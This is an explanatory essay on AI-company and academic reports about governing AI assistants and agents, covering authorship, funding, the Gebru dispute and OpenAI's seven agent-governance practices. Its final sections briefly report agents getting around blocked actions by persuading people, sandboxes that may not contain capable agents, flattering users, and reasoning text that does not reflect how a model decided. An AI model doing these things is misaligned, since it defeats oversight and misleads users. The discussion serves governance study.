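# Joint reports by academics and AI developers on the ethics and governance of AI assistants and agents

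## What the reports are and who wrote them

Several AI developers have published long reports on how AI assistants and agents should behave and who should be responsible for the harm they cause. Company staff write most of the text, and academics co-author the reports or read drafts. The reports are normative, meaning they set out what developers, governments and users should do, whereas an ordinary technical paper describes what a system can do.

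The two best-known reports come from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. OpenAI released *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, in December 2023. It proposes seven practices for keeping agents safe and accountable, in under twenty pages of main text. Google DeepMind released *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, by Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in April 2024. It has 211 pages before the bibliography and covers subjects from manipulation and privacy to the economy and the climate. The announcement on the company's website, *The ethics of advanced AI assistants* by Gabriel and Manzini (2024), described the work as one of the company's largest projects in ethics foresight, the attempt to work out the moral problems of a technology before it is in wide use.

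Shavit and colleagues call their text a white paper, which is a document an organisation issues to explain a problem and suggest a way of handling it. The label does not imply peer review or commit the organisation to anything. Gabriel and colleagues call theirs a paper, though its first page has a Google DeepMind copyright notice and its twenty chapters make it look more like an edited book.

To decide how much weight to give such a report, readers need to know how the company organised the work and what, if anything, the text commits developers to. They also need to know how independent the academics were when helping a company write about the ethics of its own products.

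### Assistants and agents

Gabriel and colleagues define an AI assistant as an artificial agent with a natural-language interface, whose function is to plan and carry out actions for a user, in one or more domains, in line with the user's expectations. By their definition, an agent perceives an environment and acts on it autonomously in pursuit of a goal, unlike a calculator or a translation program. In their example, a user asks for a restaurant booking, and the assistant asks about cuisine and timing, checks the calendar, searches the web, presents options and fills in the restaurant's form. The assistant works out the steps toward a goal the user has set. It is meant to meet the user's expectations, which go beyond the literal instruction, so it should check with the user before doing something surprising.

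Because the definition is based on function, a system that sends an email nothing like what its user wanted is still an assistant, but one that has malfunctioned. That description is more useful to anyone investigating the harm than saying the system is not an assistant at all, which would follow if being an assistant meant having the ability to carry out tasks as the user expects. Gabriel and colleagues also left out any moral test because people can reasonably disagree about which goals such systems may pursue, so an assistant that manipulates its user still counts as one.

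Shavit and colleagues start from a property that systems have to a greater or lesser degree. They call it agenticness: how far a system can achieve complex goals in complex environments, adapting as it goes and with little direct supervision. An agentic AI system, or agent, is one with a lot of it. They split the property into four components and give an example of each:

- **Goal complexity.** A system that correctly answers analytical questions about law and programming has more of it than a classifier that only sorts the same questions by subject.
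- **Environmental complexity.** A program that plays any board game expertly can succeed in more environments than one that plays only chess.
- **Adaptability.** Human customer-service staff can handle a request nobody foresaw, and a rule-based phone system can't.
- **Independent execution.** A car that drives itself under certain conditions needs less human operation than an ordinary car.

On this view no clear line separates agents from a system like GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time.

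The two definitions overlap but differ. A self-driving car has some agenticness in OpenAI's sense, but Gabriel and colleagues explicitly distinguish vehicle-control software from assistants because it handles only a narrow range of inputs and outputs. A chatbot built to run errands that did them badly would be an assistant under their definition but barely an agent under OpenAI's. In practice, both groups were mostly thinking about products built on large language models, and Gabriel and colleagues cite the OpenAI paper when they explain what an artificial agent does.

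### Developer, deployer and user

Shavit and colleagues name three main parties involved with an agent. The model developer builds the AI model that powers the agent, and so broadly determines what it can do. The system deployer builds and runs the product around the model, including its standing instructions, the tools it can use and the interface. The user starts a particular session and gives the agent its goals. The compute provider, which operates the chips, is less directly involved.

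One company can hold several of these roles. If an outside firm builds a scheduling assistant on OpenAI's platform, OpenAI is both the model developer, because it made GPT-4, and a system deployer, because it serves the model and connects it to tools. The outside firm is also a system deployer, because it designs the interface and writes the instructions. The customer who wants to arrange a meeting is the user.

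Separating the developer, deployer and user helps establish who should have done what when something goes wrong. In *Practices for Governing Agentic Systems*, a talk for OpenAI's online forum, Shavit (2024) imagined a user who asks for a California roll from a local restaurant and gets a non-refundable $2,000 plane ticket from California to Japan. The developer could have made the model more reliable, the deployer could have required confirmation before any payment, and the user could have withheld their credit card number. Since each could have prevented the loss, each can blame the others, which leaves nobody with much reason to fix the problem. Shavit proposes agreeing beforehand on what each party is expected to do, so that it is clear afterwards who didn't do it.

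OpenAI's scheme does not determine who is liable. In a footnote, Shavit and colleagues give the example of an agent that makes medical diagnoses. More responsibility may fall on the user if the user is a hospital doctor, and more on the deployer if the product is a consumer app. Gabriel and colleagues consider a broader set of parties, made up of users, developers and society at large. Society is not a separate party in OpenAI's scheme, although Shavit and colleagues do discuss effects on it.

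### Authors and advisers

Academics can take part in a company report in three ways. Outside authors have no listed affiliation with the company and are responsible for the text. Dual-affiliated authors are also responsible for it, but they are listed with both the company and a university, so readers can't count them as outsiders. Acknowledged advisers have commented on the work but aren't responsible for the text, and the authors may have taken all, some or none of their advice.

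| | Gabriel and colleagues (Google DeepMind) | Shavit and colleagues (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|
| Named authors | 57 | 16 |
| Company affiliation only | 50 | none printed |
| Company and university | 2 | none printed |
| No company affiliation | 5 | none printed |
| People thanked | 38 | 24 |

The DeepMind report lists 57 authors, 50 of them only with Google bodies: 35 under Google DeepMind, 14 under Google Research and one under Jigsaw, another Google unit. Two have affiliations both inside and outside Google. They are Benjamin Lange, of Google Research and the Ludwig-Maximilians-Universität in Munich, and Lize Alberts, of Google Research, Oxford and Stellenbosch. The five outside authors are Matija Franklin (University College London), Josh A. Goldstein (the Center for Security and Emerging Technology), Michael Klenk (Delft University of Technology), Shannon Vallor (University of Edinburgh)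 and Joel Lehman (listed as "Independent"). Since only seven authors have any listing outside Google, "joint report" is a fair description only if it isn't taken to mean an equal partnership. The affiliations don't show who paid whom, or for what.

OpenAI's paper prints no affiliations, only a contact address at openai.com, so its authors' employers have to be established from other sources. Shavit told the forum that he did the work while on the company's policy research team, together with "a whole bunch of co-authors from policy research", and he compared that team to a think tank inside a larger organisation. Other documents list roles at OpenAI for some of his co-authors. The company's list of contributors to GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, names Sandhini Agarwal as policy research lead and puts Lama Ahmad and Rosie Campbell among the leaders of red teaming (deliberate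 attempts to make a system misbehave). Brundage, in *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, described his job there as advising the company's executives and board. Alex Beutel appears under safety leadership in OpenAI's list for o1, but that model came later, so the list is weaker evidence of where he worked in December 2023.

Including Shavit, that makes six of the sixteen authors. For the other ten, the evidence is Shavit's account of the group and the absence of any outside institution from the paper. This seems enough to call it a company paper with academic advisers rather than a co-authored one, but not enough to confirm that all sixteen were employees on the day of release. The PDF lists Beutel as an author and thanks Andrea Vallone for comments, while OpenAI's web page for *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* lists Vallone as an author and omits Beutel.

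In the acknowledgements, Shavit and colleagues thank 24 people for advice that was "integral in the development of this white paper", including the academics Seth Lazar, Rebecca Crootof, Gillian Hadfield and Rob Reich. Some of these academics already had ties to the authors' work. Hadfield had co-written a 2023 paper on regulating frontier AI with three of the sixteen authors, Shavit, Brundage and Cullen O'Keefe, and the white paper cites Crootof on the purposes that a human in the loop can serve. The list also includes insiders such as Ashyana-Jasmine Kachra, who was a red-teaming leader for GPT-4V, and Michael Lampe, who worked on external red teaming for o1, so counting all 24 as outside reviewers would overstate how much outside scrutiny the paper had.

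Some advisers on each report came from the other company. Shavit and colleagues thank Meredith Ringel Morris and Laura Weidinger, who both co-wrote the DeepMind report. Gabriel and colleagues thank Brundage, Toby Ord, Leif Wenar and 35 others. Both reports thank Lazar and Dan Hendrycks. Neither acknowledgement records which passages a person read or whether they agreed with them, so a name there is evidence only of contact.

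Neither document gives anyone's discipline, so a reader can't count the philosophers from the names alone. Gabriel and colleagues say their writing groups mixed subject experts, ethicists, scientists, engineers, designers and developers. The philosophy is easier to find in the text. Lange and six co-authors wrote the chapter on definitions, which compares two methods. Conceptual analysis works out what people already mean by a term, while conceptual engineering works out what it would be most useful for the term to mean. The chapter adopts conceptual engineering, on the view that "AI assistant" is too new and too loosely used to have a settled meaning to analyse.

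### Recommendations and commitments

In these reports, a recommendation is a non-binding statement of what developers in general should do. A commitment is a company's statement that it will do a specified thing, and outsiders can compare the company's conduct with it. The two are easy to confuse when a developer publishes the recommendation, because readers may take "developers should" to mean "we will".

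Gabriel and colleagues end with a long list of recommendations. They recommend, for example, that developers try to anticipate who will lack access to assistants and consider being more open about the energy their models use. These two recommendations apply to Google DeepMind as a developer, but they include no dates, quantities or commitments by Google. Others are for policymakers and researchers, on whose behalf Google could not make commitments.

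Shavit and colleagues are more tentative still. They write that they have no strong recommendations yet on how to structure accountability, and they follow each practice with a list of open questions. The main text suggests that the developers of the most advanced models could test them for dangerous abilities, such as writing propaganda tailored to individuals or assisting in cyberattacks. OpenAI's commitment to run such tests, as part of its "Preparedness" work, appears only in a footnote. OpenAI (2023) described its processes for tracking and guarding against catastrophic risks from its models in a separate document, the Preparedness Framework (Beta) of 18 December 2023.

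OpenAI made a more specific pledge the same year, in its update on frontier risk for the UK AI Safety Summit. It wrote that it planned to dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by June 2023 to the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The word "planned" leaves some room to back out, but the pledge gives a quantity, a baseline date and a purpose, so someone with access to the company's records could check whether OpenAI kept it. There is no comparable way to check whether developers have "considered" something.

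OpenAI took one concrete step alongside the white paper, offering grants of $10,000 to $100,000 for research on the effects of agentic systems and how to make them safe. Campbell led the programme, according to Shavit. A university notice, UMBC's *OpenAI research grants*, gave a deadline of 20 January 2024 and a project length of three to eight months. The programme has since closed.

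## Many-author reports and the dispute over company research, 2018 to 2023

Company researchers and academics had been writing long policy reports together for several years before OpenAI published its paper on agents. Three of these reports, from 2018, 2020 and July 2023, involved many of the people who later worked on the OpenAI and DeepMind reports, and include notes explaining what being listed as an author does and doesn't mean. Over the same years, critics began to ask whether anyone should trust AI ethics research that AI companies fund or take part in, and a dispute at Google in 2020 gave them a prominent example.

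### Three reports and their authorship notes

The earliest of the three, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), came out of universities. It examined how criminals, terrorists and authoritarian states might use AI for hacking, drone attacks or propaganda, and how to prevent this. Miles Brundage was then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and Shahar Avin was at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. In February 2017 they chaired a two-day workshop in Oxford, which their two centres organised with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. The workshop followed Chatham House rules, which let participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. On the second day a smaller group agreed that the field needed a research agenda and voted on which safeguards looked useful and workable. Brundage, Avin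 and others then wrote a draft and sent it to all the attendees and other experts.

Sixteen of the 36 listed participants became authors. Staff from Google, DeepMind and Microsoft attended, but none of them signed the report. Of the 26 authors, 17 were at universities and three (Jack Clark, Michael Page and Dario Amodei) were at OpenAI. The other six worked for non-profit organisations or for Endgame, a security firm. The Future of Life Institute, a charity, paid for part of the work.

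Brundage and colleagues write that not all workshop participants necessarily endorse all the findings, which protects people who came to Oxford but didn't sign. The authors also admit to "many disagreements" among themselves, and argue that uncertainty is no reason to put off precautions. Readers can't tell from this admission whether OpenAI's three authors, for example, supported a particular recommendation.

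By 2020 Brundage had moved to OpenAI. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) argued that many AI companies had published ethical principles, but outsiders had little means of checking whether they followed them. They proposed "verifiable claims", meaning statements precise enough to be false and open to evidence for or against. Their examples include a developer's promise to follow the data-usage rules it has specified and a promise to act in line with society's interests. The second is much harder to check because it is so broad. The ten recommendations include research into outside audits, payments to people who find bias or safety flaws, and more government money for academics' computing power, so that people with no financial stake in a company can test what it says about its systems.

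This report also began with a workshop, held in San Francisco in April 2019. Some of the eventual authors organised it, and 14 of the 35 attendees became authors. Five corresponding authors then led the writing. Brundage and Gretchen Krueger were at OpenAI, and Avin and Haydn Belfield were at Cambridge. The fifth, Jasmine Wang, was listed with two Canadian research institutions but had done part of the work while at OpenAI. The report had 59 authors, including ten from OpenAI, five from Google and one from Intel. One of the ten, Gillian Hadfield, was also listed with the University of Toronto.

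In an appendix, Brundage and colleagues describe how they worked and what they think went wrong. Fewer than a third of the workshop participants were women, and the authors say the workshop should also have included more people from other groups, including people of colour, people with disabilities and people from low-income communities. Specialists drafted the parts closest to their expertise, and outside reviewers commented on particular portions, but nobody formally peer reviewed the whole report. Partly in response to the reviewers, the authors narrowed the subject from trust in AI development generally to verifiable claims.

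The authorship note is more explicit than the one from 2018. People could qualify as authors by writing, doing research or reviewing a section, and some contributed by taking part in the workshop or in later discussions. Except for the five corresponding authors, being listed "does not imply endorsement of all aspects of the report", and the note doesn't identify which parts the other 54 endorse.

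In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) focus on what governments should require of developers, rather than what developers might do voluntarily. They define "frontier AI" as highly capable general-purpose models that could have abilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety. They call for safety standards, registration and reporting requirements that let regulators see what developers are doing, and ways to enforce the standards, possibly including licences. They describe industry self-regulation as an important first step that is unlikely to be enough.

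The paper credits six people with convening the project and setting its direction. Three worked for AI developers: Jade Leung and Cullen O'Keefe at OpenAI, and Joslyn Barnhart at Google DeepMind. The other three were Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, the economist Anton Korinek, and Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. Only Anderljung, Leung and O'Keefe, two of the three from OpenAI, have a credit that mentions writing and research. This project also had a workshop, but its participants discussed an existing draft, whereas the Oxford meeting came before any draft.

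The note on this paper says that, given the size of the group, authorship does not entail endorsing every claim, and it makes no exception for the people who led the work. It also says that authorship does not signal endorsement by an author's organisation. This matters because the paper recommends binding rules on the companies that employed a third of its authors. Readers cannot infer from O'Keefe's authorship, for example, whether OpenAI wanted the licensing that the paper discusses.

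| | Brundage and colleagues, 2018 | Brundage and colleagues, 2020 | Anderljung and colleagues, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | 26 | 59 | 24 |
| At OpenAI | 3 | 10 | 4 |
| At Google or Google DeepMind | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| At other large technology companies or AI developers | 0 | 1 (Intel) | 2 (Microsoft, Cohere For AI) |
| Workshop | Before drafting | Before drafting | On a draft |
| Who need not endorse everything | Workshop participants | All but five authors | All authors, and their employers |

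The companies in the table account for about 12% of the authors in 2018, 27% in 2020 and 33% in 2023. The later OpenAI and DeepMind reports, which list few outside authors or none, were much more clearly company products. Five documents are too few to establish a trend, though, and a count of names doesn't show who wrote what.

Counting academics by their listed affiliations can also mislead. *Frontier AI Regulation* lists Yonadav Shavit with Harvard, but according to a note he did the work as an independent contractor for OpenAI. Five months later he was lead author on OpenAI's paper on agents. Affiliations also changed between the 2020 report and *Frontier AI Regulation* in 2023. Leung went from the Future of Humanity Institute to OpenAI, and Sara Hooker went from Google Brain to Cohere For AI.

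Brundage and Avin are the only people who signed all three. O'Keefe signed the second and third, then joined Brundage and Shavit on the OpenAI agents paper. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof co-wrote the 2018 report and is thanked in the acknowledgements of the next two. Iason Gabriel and Laura Weidinger advised on the 2020 report, four years before their own report at DeepMind came out. Such overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, and it let people bring experience from one project to the next.

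### The Stochastic Parrots dispute

Authorship notes deal with disagreement among people who have all agreed to publish, but they don't help when an employer objects to publication. Most large companies review their employees' research before publication, for example to catch trade secrets. In late 2020, one such review at Google led to a public dispute.

Timnit Gebru, a co-leader of Google's Ethical AI team, wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots: Can Language Models Be Too Big?" with six other people. The paper was about the risks of large language models, which Google was developing. Four of her co-authors were Google employees, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Google AI ethicist says she was fired after challenging company on diversity* (2020), and Vice reported that the other two were at the University of Washington. The group submitted the paper to an academic conference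 on fairness, accountability and transparency that Gebru had helped found.

Google asked Gebru to retract the paper or at least take its employees' names off it. She asked Megan Kacholia, a vice president of Google Research, for an explanation. Gebru offered to remove her name if the company met conditions that included openness about how it had reviewed the paper. Otherwise, she wrote, she would agree a date to leave. She also emailed an internal group for women and their allies, criticising the company's record on diversity and describing what had happened to her paper. The next day Google ended her employment, telling her that it couldn't meet her demands, that it respected her decision to leave, and that parts of the group email were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager".

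Gebru says Google fired her. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI division, told staff that she had offered to resign and that the company had accepted. Fortune (2020) noted that both sides agree that the request to withdraw the paper came first. Each version has some basis, because Gebru had made a conditional offer to leave after a transition period. Google treated the offer as a resignation, effective immediately, and cited a separate email as a reason for not waiting.

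Google's account of the paper comes from the same email by Dean. The company declined to comment on Gebru's departure and, according to a later Fortune article (2020), referred reporters to the email instead. VentureBeat (2020) reported that Dean complained in it of short notice and criticised the paper for omitting relevant research, including work on reducing bias. Google employees disputed his account in a public letter, which VentureBeat also summarised. They wrote that a subject expert and Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, had approved the paper in September, that nearly 30 colleagues had assessed it, and that leadership had provided no written feedback. By then, 1,600 Google employees and more than 2,600 people outside the company had signed a letter of protest.

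Reviewers often make criticisms like Dean's, and authors can usually deal with missing references by adding them. The criticisms don't explain why Google offered the alternative of taking its employees' names off the paper. If the paper was too weak to publish, this would not have made it any stronger, though it would have separated Google from the argument. The best case for the company is probably that an employer may reasonably decide which work appears under its name, but Dean had given a scholarly reason rather than this reputational one.

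The university authors were in a different position because Google didn't employ them. Emily M. Bender, a professor of computational linguistics at the University of Washington, gave MIT Technology Review (2020) a copy of the draft but asked it not to publish the text because the authors didn't want such an early version circulating. Readers could therefore learn what the paper argued within days. The conference published the finished paper in 2021. Language Log's *Stochastic parrots* lists the authors as Bender, Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and "Shmargaret Shmitchell", a pseudonym for Margaret Mitchell, another leader of the Ethical AI team, whom Google also removed. Three of the original seven authors are not listed.

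Having outside authors made it possible to publish the paper, but it didn't protect the employees' credit for it or Gebru's job. The university authors could publish because they had the text and were willing to proceed without the company. An outside author who contributes to one chapter of a report that a company edits and releases has much less power. They can withdraw their name or complain publicly, but probably can't publish the report.

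Later that December, Reuters (2020) reported in *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* that Google had introduced a wider policy that year, a "sensitive topics" review. Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations teams before pursuing subjects such as face analysis, sentiment analysis, and the sorting of people by race, gender or politics. In at least three cases, according to internal messages and interviews, Google asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light.

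Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists' Research on 'Sensitive Topics'* (2020) lists more of the topics, including the oil industry, China, self-driving vehicles and any study of bias in Google's own services. Eight current and former employees said the process was in addition to the standard check for things like trade secrets. In one case, authors removed a discussion of legal risks from their paper. In another, a senior manager told researchers who had written a study on content recommendation to "take great care to strike a positive tone", and added that this didn't mean hiding from "the real challenges".

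Google declined to comment on that report, so the manager's second sentence is about the nearest thing in it to a defence. On a generous reading, the company was editing tone and leaving findings alone, while on a harsher one it was censoring its researchers, a possibility that TechRadar's *Google tells its scientists to be more positive about AI* raised in a heading. Someone reading a published paper can't tell which is right, because they can't see the sentences a reviewer removed. The early consultation matters more here than the late edits, because a researcher who expects trouble with the lawyers may pick another subject, leaving no draft for a colleague to leak.

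Gebru said that Google had to approve everything its researchers published. If so, it presumably had to approve the participation of the five Google authors in the 2020 joint report on verifiable claims, which came out eight months before the dispute. Their names on the report suggest that Google was content for it to appear, but give little indication of what they would have written without a review.

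### Company money in universities

Bender could act freely because Google didn't pay her salary, but companies can support academics in other ways. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) was an early attempt to count how many academics had received such support. Mohamed Abdalla was at the University of Toronto and Moustafa Abdalla at Harvard Medical School. They compared large technology companies with the tobacco industry, which had spent decades funding scientists, and their title plays on Project Whitecoat, a covert tobacco-industry effort to recruit sympathetic researchers.

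They drew on the history of tobacco for four reasons a company might fund universities: to look socially responsible, to influence what universities do, to influence what individual scientists study, or to find academics who would be useful to it. They then looked for signs that technology money could serve each purpose. For the third, they examined all 267 tenure-track research professors in computer science at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto. Using personal websites and CVs, they recorded whether each professor had ever won a grant or award from any of 14 companies, including Google and OpenAI, and whether one of these companies had paid for any of the professor's graduate or postdoctoral work or had employed them, even as an intern. They marked the answer as unknown where a website had too little information.

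| | Direct company funding, of those with known answers | Same, as a share of everyone | Any financial tie, of those with known answers | Same, as a share of everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 267 professors | 77 of 149 (52%) | 29% | 125 of 148 (84%) | 47% |
| The 49 with an AI ethics paper since 2015 | 19 of 33 (58%) | 39% | 32 of 33 (97%) | 65% |

The 97% figure leaves out 16 of the 49 people. If none of the 16 had a tie, the figure would be 65%, and if all of them did, it would be 98%. By the same reasoning, between 39% and 71% of the ethics group had received direct funding. Even the low ends of these ranges are high. However, a "tie" may be slight, since an internship long ago counts the same as a large current grant.

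The study also covered professors working on AI of any kind. Of the 83 whose funding status was known, 48 (58%) had received direct funding, the same share as among those who had published on ethics. The figures therefore don't suggest that companies were singling out ethicists. They fit a simpler explanation: AI as a whole relied heavily on industry money, and people who wrote about its ethics from computer science departments relied on it as much as their colleagues did. This may not be reassuring, since a field can depend on a company without the company having planned it.

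Abdalla and Abdalla write that they can't prove that companies are trying to influence academia, since the tobacco industry's motives became visible only when lawsuits forced it to release its documents. They argue that the incentives distort research anyway, because a professor who needs a grant will lean toward questions the funder likes, and years of friendly contact make the funder's view of ethics seem normal. Their evidence that funding changes results comes from other fields, such as medicine. They did not compare what funded and unfunded professors wrote about AI, so the study shows that companies had plenty of opportunity to influence this group, but not how much influence they had.

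They also found that ten of 17 opinion pieces on AI and society in *Nature* and *Science* had at least one author with a past or present financial link to the companies. Google had sponsored the main conference on fairness and accountability in each of the three years they checked. The same conference published the Stochastic Parrots paper in 2021, so Google's past sponsorship didn't give it a veto there.

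Some academics who read early versions of Abdalla and Abdalla's paper replied that peer review protects research from funders. Abdalla and Abdalla answer that public health also had peer review, and people in that field didn't consider it a solution to tobacco money. They also quote Google's statement that its work with universities is "not driven by policy influence in any way", and cite a former employee in its policy and public relations department who gave an example of deliberately using a professor to influence policy. One example can refute the words "in any way", but it doesn't show how common the practice was.

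A better reply is that companies keep their systems secret, so academics who refuse all contact with them may know too little to criticise them well. Abdalla and Abdalla concede that critical work is nearly impossible without access, and suggest that laws could force companies to grant it to unaffiliated researchers. This reply is especially strong for reports on agents, because a philosopher who has never seen how a developer tests an agent may give advice that no one can use. It supports giving academics access, but it doesn't show that they must also take the company's money or let the company decide what to publish.

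The study's sample covered computer scientists, so its percentages don't cover the philosophers and lawyers who helped with the reports on assistants and agents. One of its proposals, that every researcher post full funding information and past affiliations online, would still help readers of those reports. The note about Shavit's contract with OpenAI is a small example of such disclosure. Abdalla and Abdalla disclose that Mohamed had been an intern at Google and had funding from the Vector Institute, which gets about a third of its money from industry. They don't think disclosure is enough, and want people who study technology's effects on society to be financially independent of the companies, perhaps in departments separate from computer science.

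### Ethics washing and ethics bashing

Some critics made a broader charge, which would apply even if companies never edited a paper or funded a professor. Green (2021), in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics*, describes "ethics washing" as using the language of ethics to reduce public scrutiny and avoid costly regulation. On this view, a company can publish sensible ethics and still be ethics washing, because the work draws attention to engineers' choices and technical problems such as biased algorithms, and away from the company's power and profits. Apparent mistakes in corporate ethics may therefore be "features rather than bugs", in Green's phrase, because they are useful to the company.

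Bietti (2022), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, accepts that companies use ethics to escape regulation but objects to a common reaction she calls "ethics bashing", which treats ethics and moral philosophy as trivial. She sees moral philosophy as a form of inquiry that can examine, among other things, whether companies should regulate themselves at all. A critic who accuses a firm of using ethics to escape regulation is already making a moral argument, about fairness or the abuse of power. If critics reject moral philosophy because companies have misused it, they lose a tool for judging what the companies do.

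The strongest reply to Bietti is that her defence describes philosophy under good conditions. An inquiry can do what she says if it is free to conclude "this product should not exist" or "this company is too powerful". It is less clear that it can do so when an employer picks the topic and approves the text, and the events at Google in 2020 are a concrete reason for doubt. Green distinguishes two meanings of "tech ethics", which removes part of the disagreement. The broad sense includes scholars and activists who expose and resist technological harms, while the narrow sense refers to work that mostly comes from technology companies. Bietti's argument is convincing for the broad sense, but whether it covers a company report depends on how much freedom the writers had.

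The simple charge of ethics washing, that companies take part in ethics research only to avoid regulation, does not fit the three earlier reports well. In 2020, Brundage and colleagues mentioned accusations of ethics washing and treated them as a reason for outsiders to demand evidence. They also conceded that unequal power might prevent any correction even after someone shows that a developer's claim is false, and they said that regulation would be necessary. Anderljung and colleagues went further and asked governments to impose rules on frontier developers. A company would have had little reason to let its staff sign that report if it only wanted to avoid regulation.

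A critic could still argue that regulation of this kind might suit large developers, which can afford licences and reporting duties more easily than small rivals. The critic could also argue that the disclaimer let OpenAI and Google DeepMind be associated with a call for regulation without having to support it. Neither point shows that the authors were insincere, but the second is a valid criticism, because the paper's recommendations gained some authority from the companies' names and the companies took on no obligation in return.

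## OpenAI's 2023 paper on governing agents

*Frontier AI Regulation* asked governments to make rules for developers. Five months later, OpenAI published its own paper on who should have prevented the damage when an agent causes it, a question that any rules for agents would have to answer. Shavit and colleagues were mostly writing about systems they expected soon, and noted that GPT-4 could complete only a limited range of real-world tasks. In his talk the following spring, Shavit showed an agent whose goal was to optimise its own code. It created a second agent with the same instructions, which created another, and none of them did any work.

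### The accountability argument

The paper's main example closely resembles the California roll story from Shavit's talk. A user outside Japan tells an assistant to buy supplies for baking a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. The developer, deployer and user could each have prevented the loss in much the same ways as in that story. Shavit and colleagues add that the airline, which had no part in building or running the assistant, could also have prevented it by requiring a human to confirm the sale.

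With so many parties able to blame one another, the blame may in the worst case fall on someone who could not reasonably have prevented the loss. Shavit and colleagues draw on the economic analysis of tort law, the part of the law that deals with compensation for harm. On this view, accountability should create incentives to make harm rarer and less severe, as efficiently as possible. They conclude that at least one "human entity", which can be a company but not an AI system on its own, should be accountable for every direct harm that nobody has compensated.

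A dispute over an Air Canada chatbot shows why they exclude the system itself. In Shavit's account, the chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about a discount for bereaved travellers. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible, and lost. If the argument had succeeded, Air Canada would have had less reason to correct its chatbot, and the passenger would have had nobody to collect the money from.

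As in Shavit's talk, the remedy is to agree in advance on what to expect of each party. Shavit and colleagues call these expectations "baseline best practices". They avoid the legal term "standard of care", which means the conduct the law expects of a reasonable person, because they want the baseline to also be useful outside court. For instance, insurers could write it into policies, and legislators could turn parts of it into law. Other scholars had suggested making agents legal persons with compulsory insurance, or creating special regulatory regimes. Shavit and colleagues think these schemes address the same incentive problem, and that society needs agreed practices to solve it.

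If the developer, the deployer and the user all follow the agreed practices and the assistant still buys the ticket because of a defect nobody foresaw, the baseline identifies no one at fault. Yet the paper calls for someone to be accountable for every uncompensated harm. Strict liability, which makes a party pay whether or not it was careless, would fill this gap, but someone would still have to choose the party. If all three failed to follow the practices, the baseline would identify them without showing how to divide the cost.

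The problem grows with all four components of agenticness. An agent with harder goals and a more complex environment has more ways to fail. An adaptable agent may do something nobody specified, and if it works independently, there may be no human watching. Shavit and colleagues also note that people were already making language models more agentic by adding tools. For example, a web browser helps a model adapt, and the ability to run code helps it work independently. A deployer can therefore build an agent from a model intended for simpler uses, which makes it harder to decide what the model's developer should have foreseen.

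### The seven practices

Shavit said his group arrived at its list of practices by imagining that an agent had gone wrong and asking what somebody could reasonably have done to prevent it. He said the practices should not surprise anyone who has built such systems. Together they are meant to provide defence in depth, so that one safeguard may catch what another misses.

The first is for the deployer or user to check that the agent suits the task. A deployer can break the work into subtasks and test each one. Shavit and colleagues mention an early deployer who built a GPT-4 agent to troubleshoot Amazon's cloud service and wrote separate tests for gathering information, calculating and reasoning. A user can try the agent on a few problems whose answers they already know. The main difficulty is that an agent often has to carry out a long sequence of actions correctly, so rare errors add up.

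A hypothetical example shows how quickly this happens. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, errors are independent, and a single error ruins the task, its chance of completing a 50-step task is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. To complete 99% of such tasks, it would need to be about 99.98% reliable at each step, which means roughly one error in 5,000 steps. Real agents may notice and repair mistakes, so this calculation can be too pessimistic. Even so, an agent could do well on every subtask and still fail the whole task too often to be useful.

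Shavit and colleagues know of few better solutions than testing the whole agent in conditions as close as possible to real use. Even then, testers can't anticipate every unusual event. Shavit and colleagues note that a similar difficulty significantly slowed the deployment of self-driving cars.

Some actions are too risky to leave to an agent, even one that has done well in tests. The deployer can require the user's approval for these actions or block them entirely, and the developer and user can set limits of their own. The paper's examples include requiring approval for large, irreversible payments and a "time out" that stops a long-running agent until a human reauthorises it. In the cheesecake example, asking the user to confirm a flight to Tokyo would probably have prevented the purchase. But someone who has to approve many actions quickly, with little context, may start approving everything.

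Blocking an action has a different weakness, which is that the agent may find a way around the block, for example by emailing a person and persuading them to take the action. Deployers can restrict the agent's network access or run it in a sandbox, a computing environment sealed off from other systems. However, "Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" warns that existing sandboxes may not contain highly capable agents.

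Default behaviour matters because users don't want to explain all their preferences before getting help with a cake. The developer would train the model to make sensible assumptions, for example that users would rather not spend money, and to choose the least disruptive way of reaching a goal. The deployer could add to these defaults through the product's standing instructions. Either could also design the agent to ask for clarification when the user's goal is unclear, though frequent questions are tiresome and may require users to reveal private information. Knowing more about the user doesn't guarantee better behaviour, since some models infer a person's beliefs and tell them what they seem to want to hear. The paper leaves open how to divide responsibility when a deployer builds an agent that the model's developer never intended the model for.

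Legibility means letting the user see what the agent is doing and why. The deployer would show the user the agent's reasoning, the results it gets from tools and its messages to other agents. At a minimum, the user would get a ledger of the agent's actions. A ledger slows the agent down less than requiring approvals, but the user reads it afterwards, so it works best for actions that are easy to reverse.

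Many language models can write out their reasoning before acting, in a text called a chain of thought. Shavit and colleagues describe this text as a "convenient source of truth" about how a system reached its decision, but they also cite research in which models did not rely on it. That warning deserves more weight than the description, because a user who reads reasoning that did not produce the action may become more confident without being better informed. The text can also be too long for a person to follow. Asking the agent to explain itself afterwards doesn't solve the problem, because it is likely to make up a reason.

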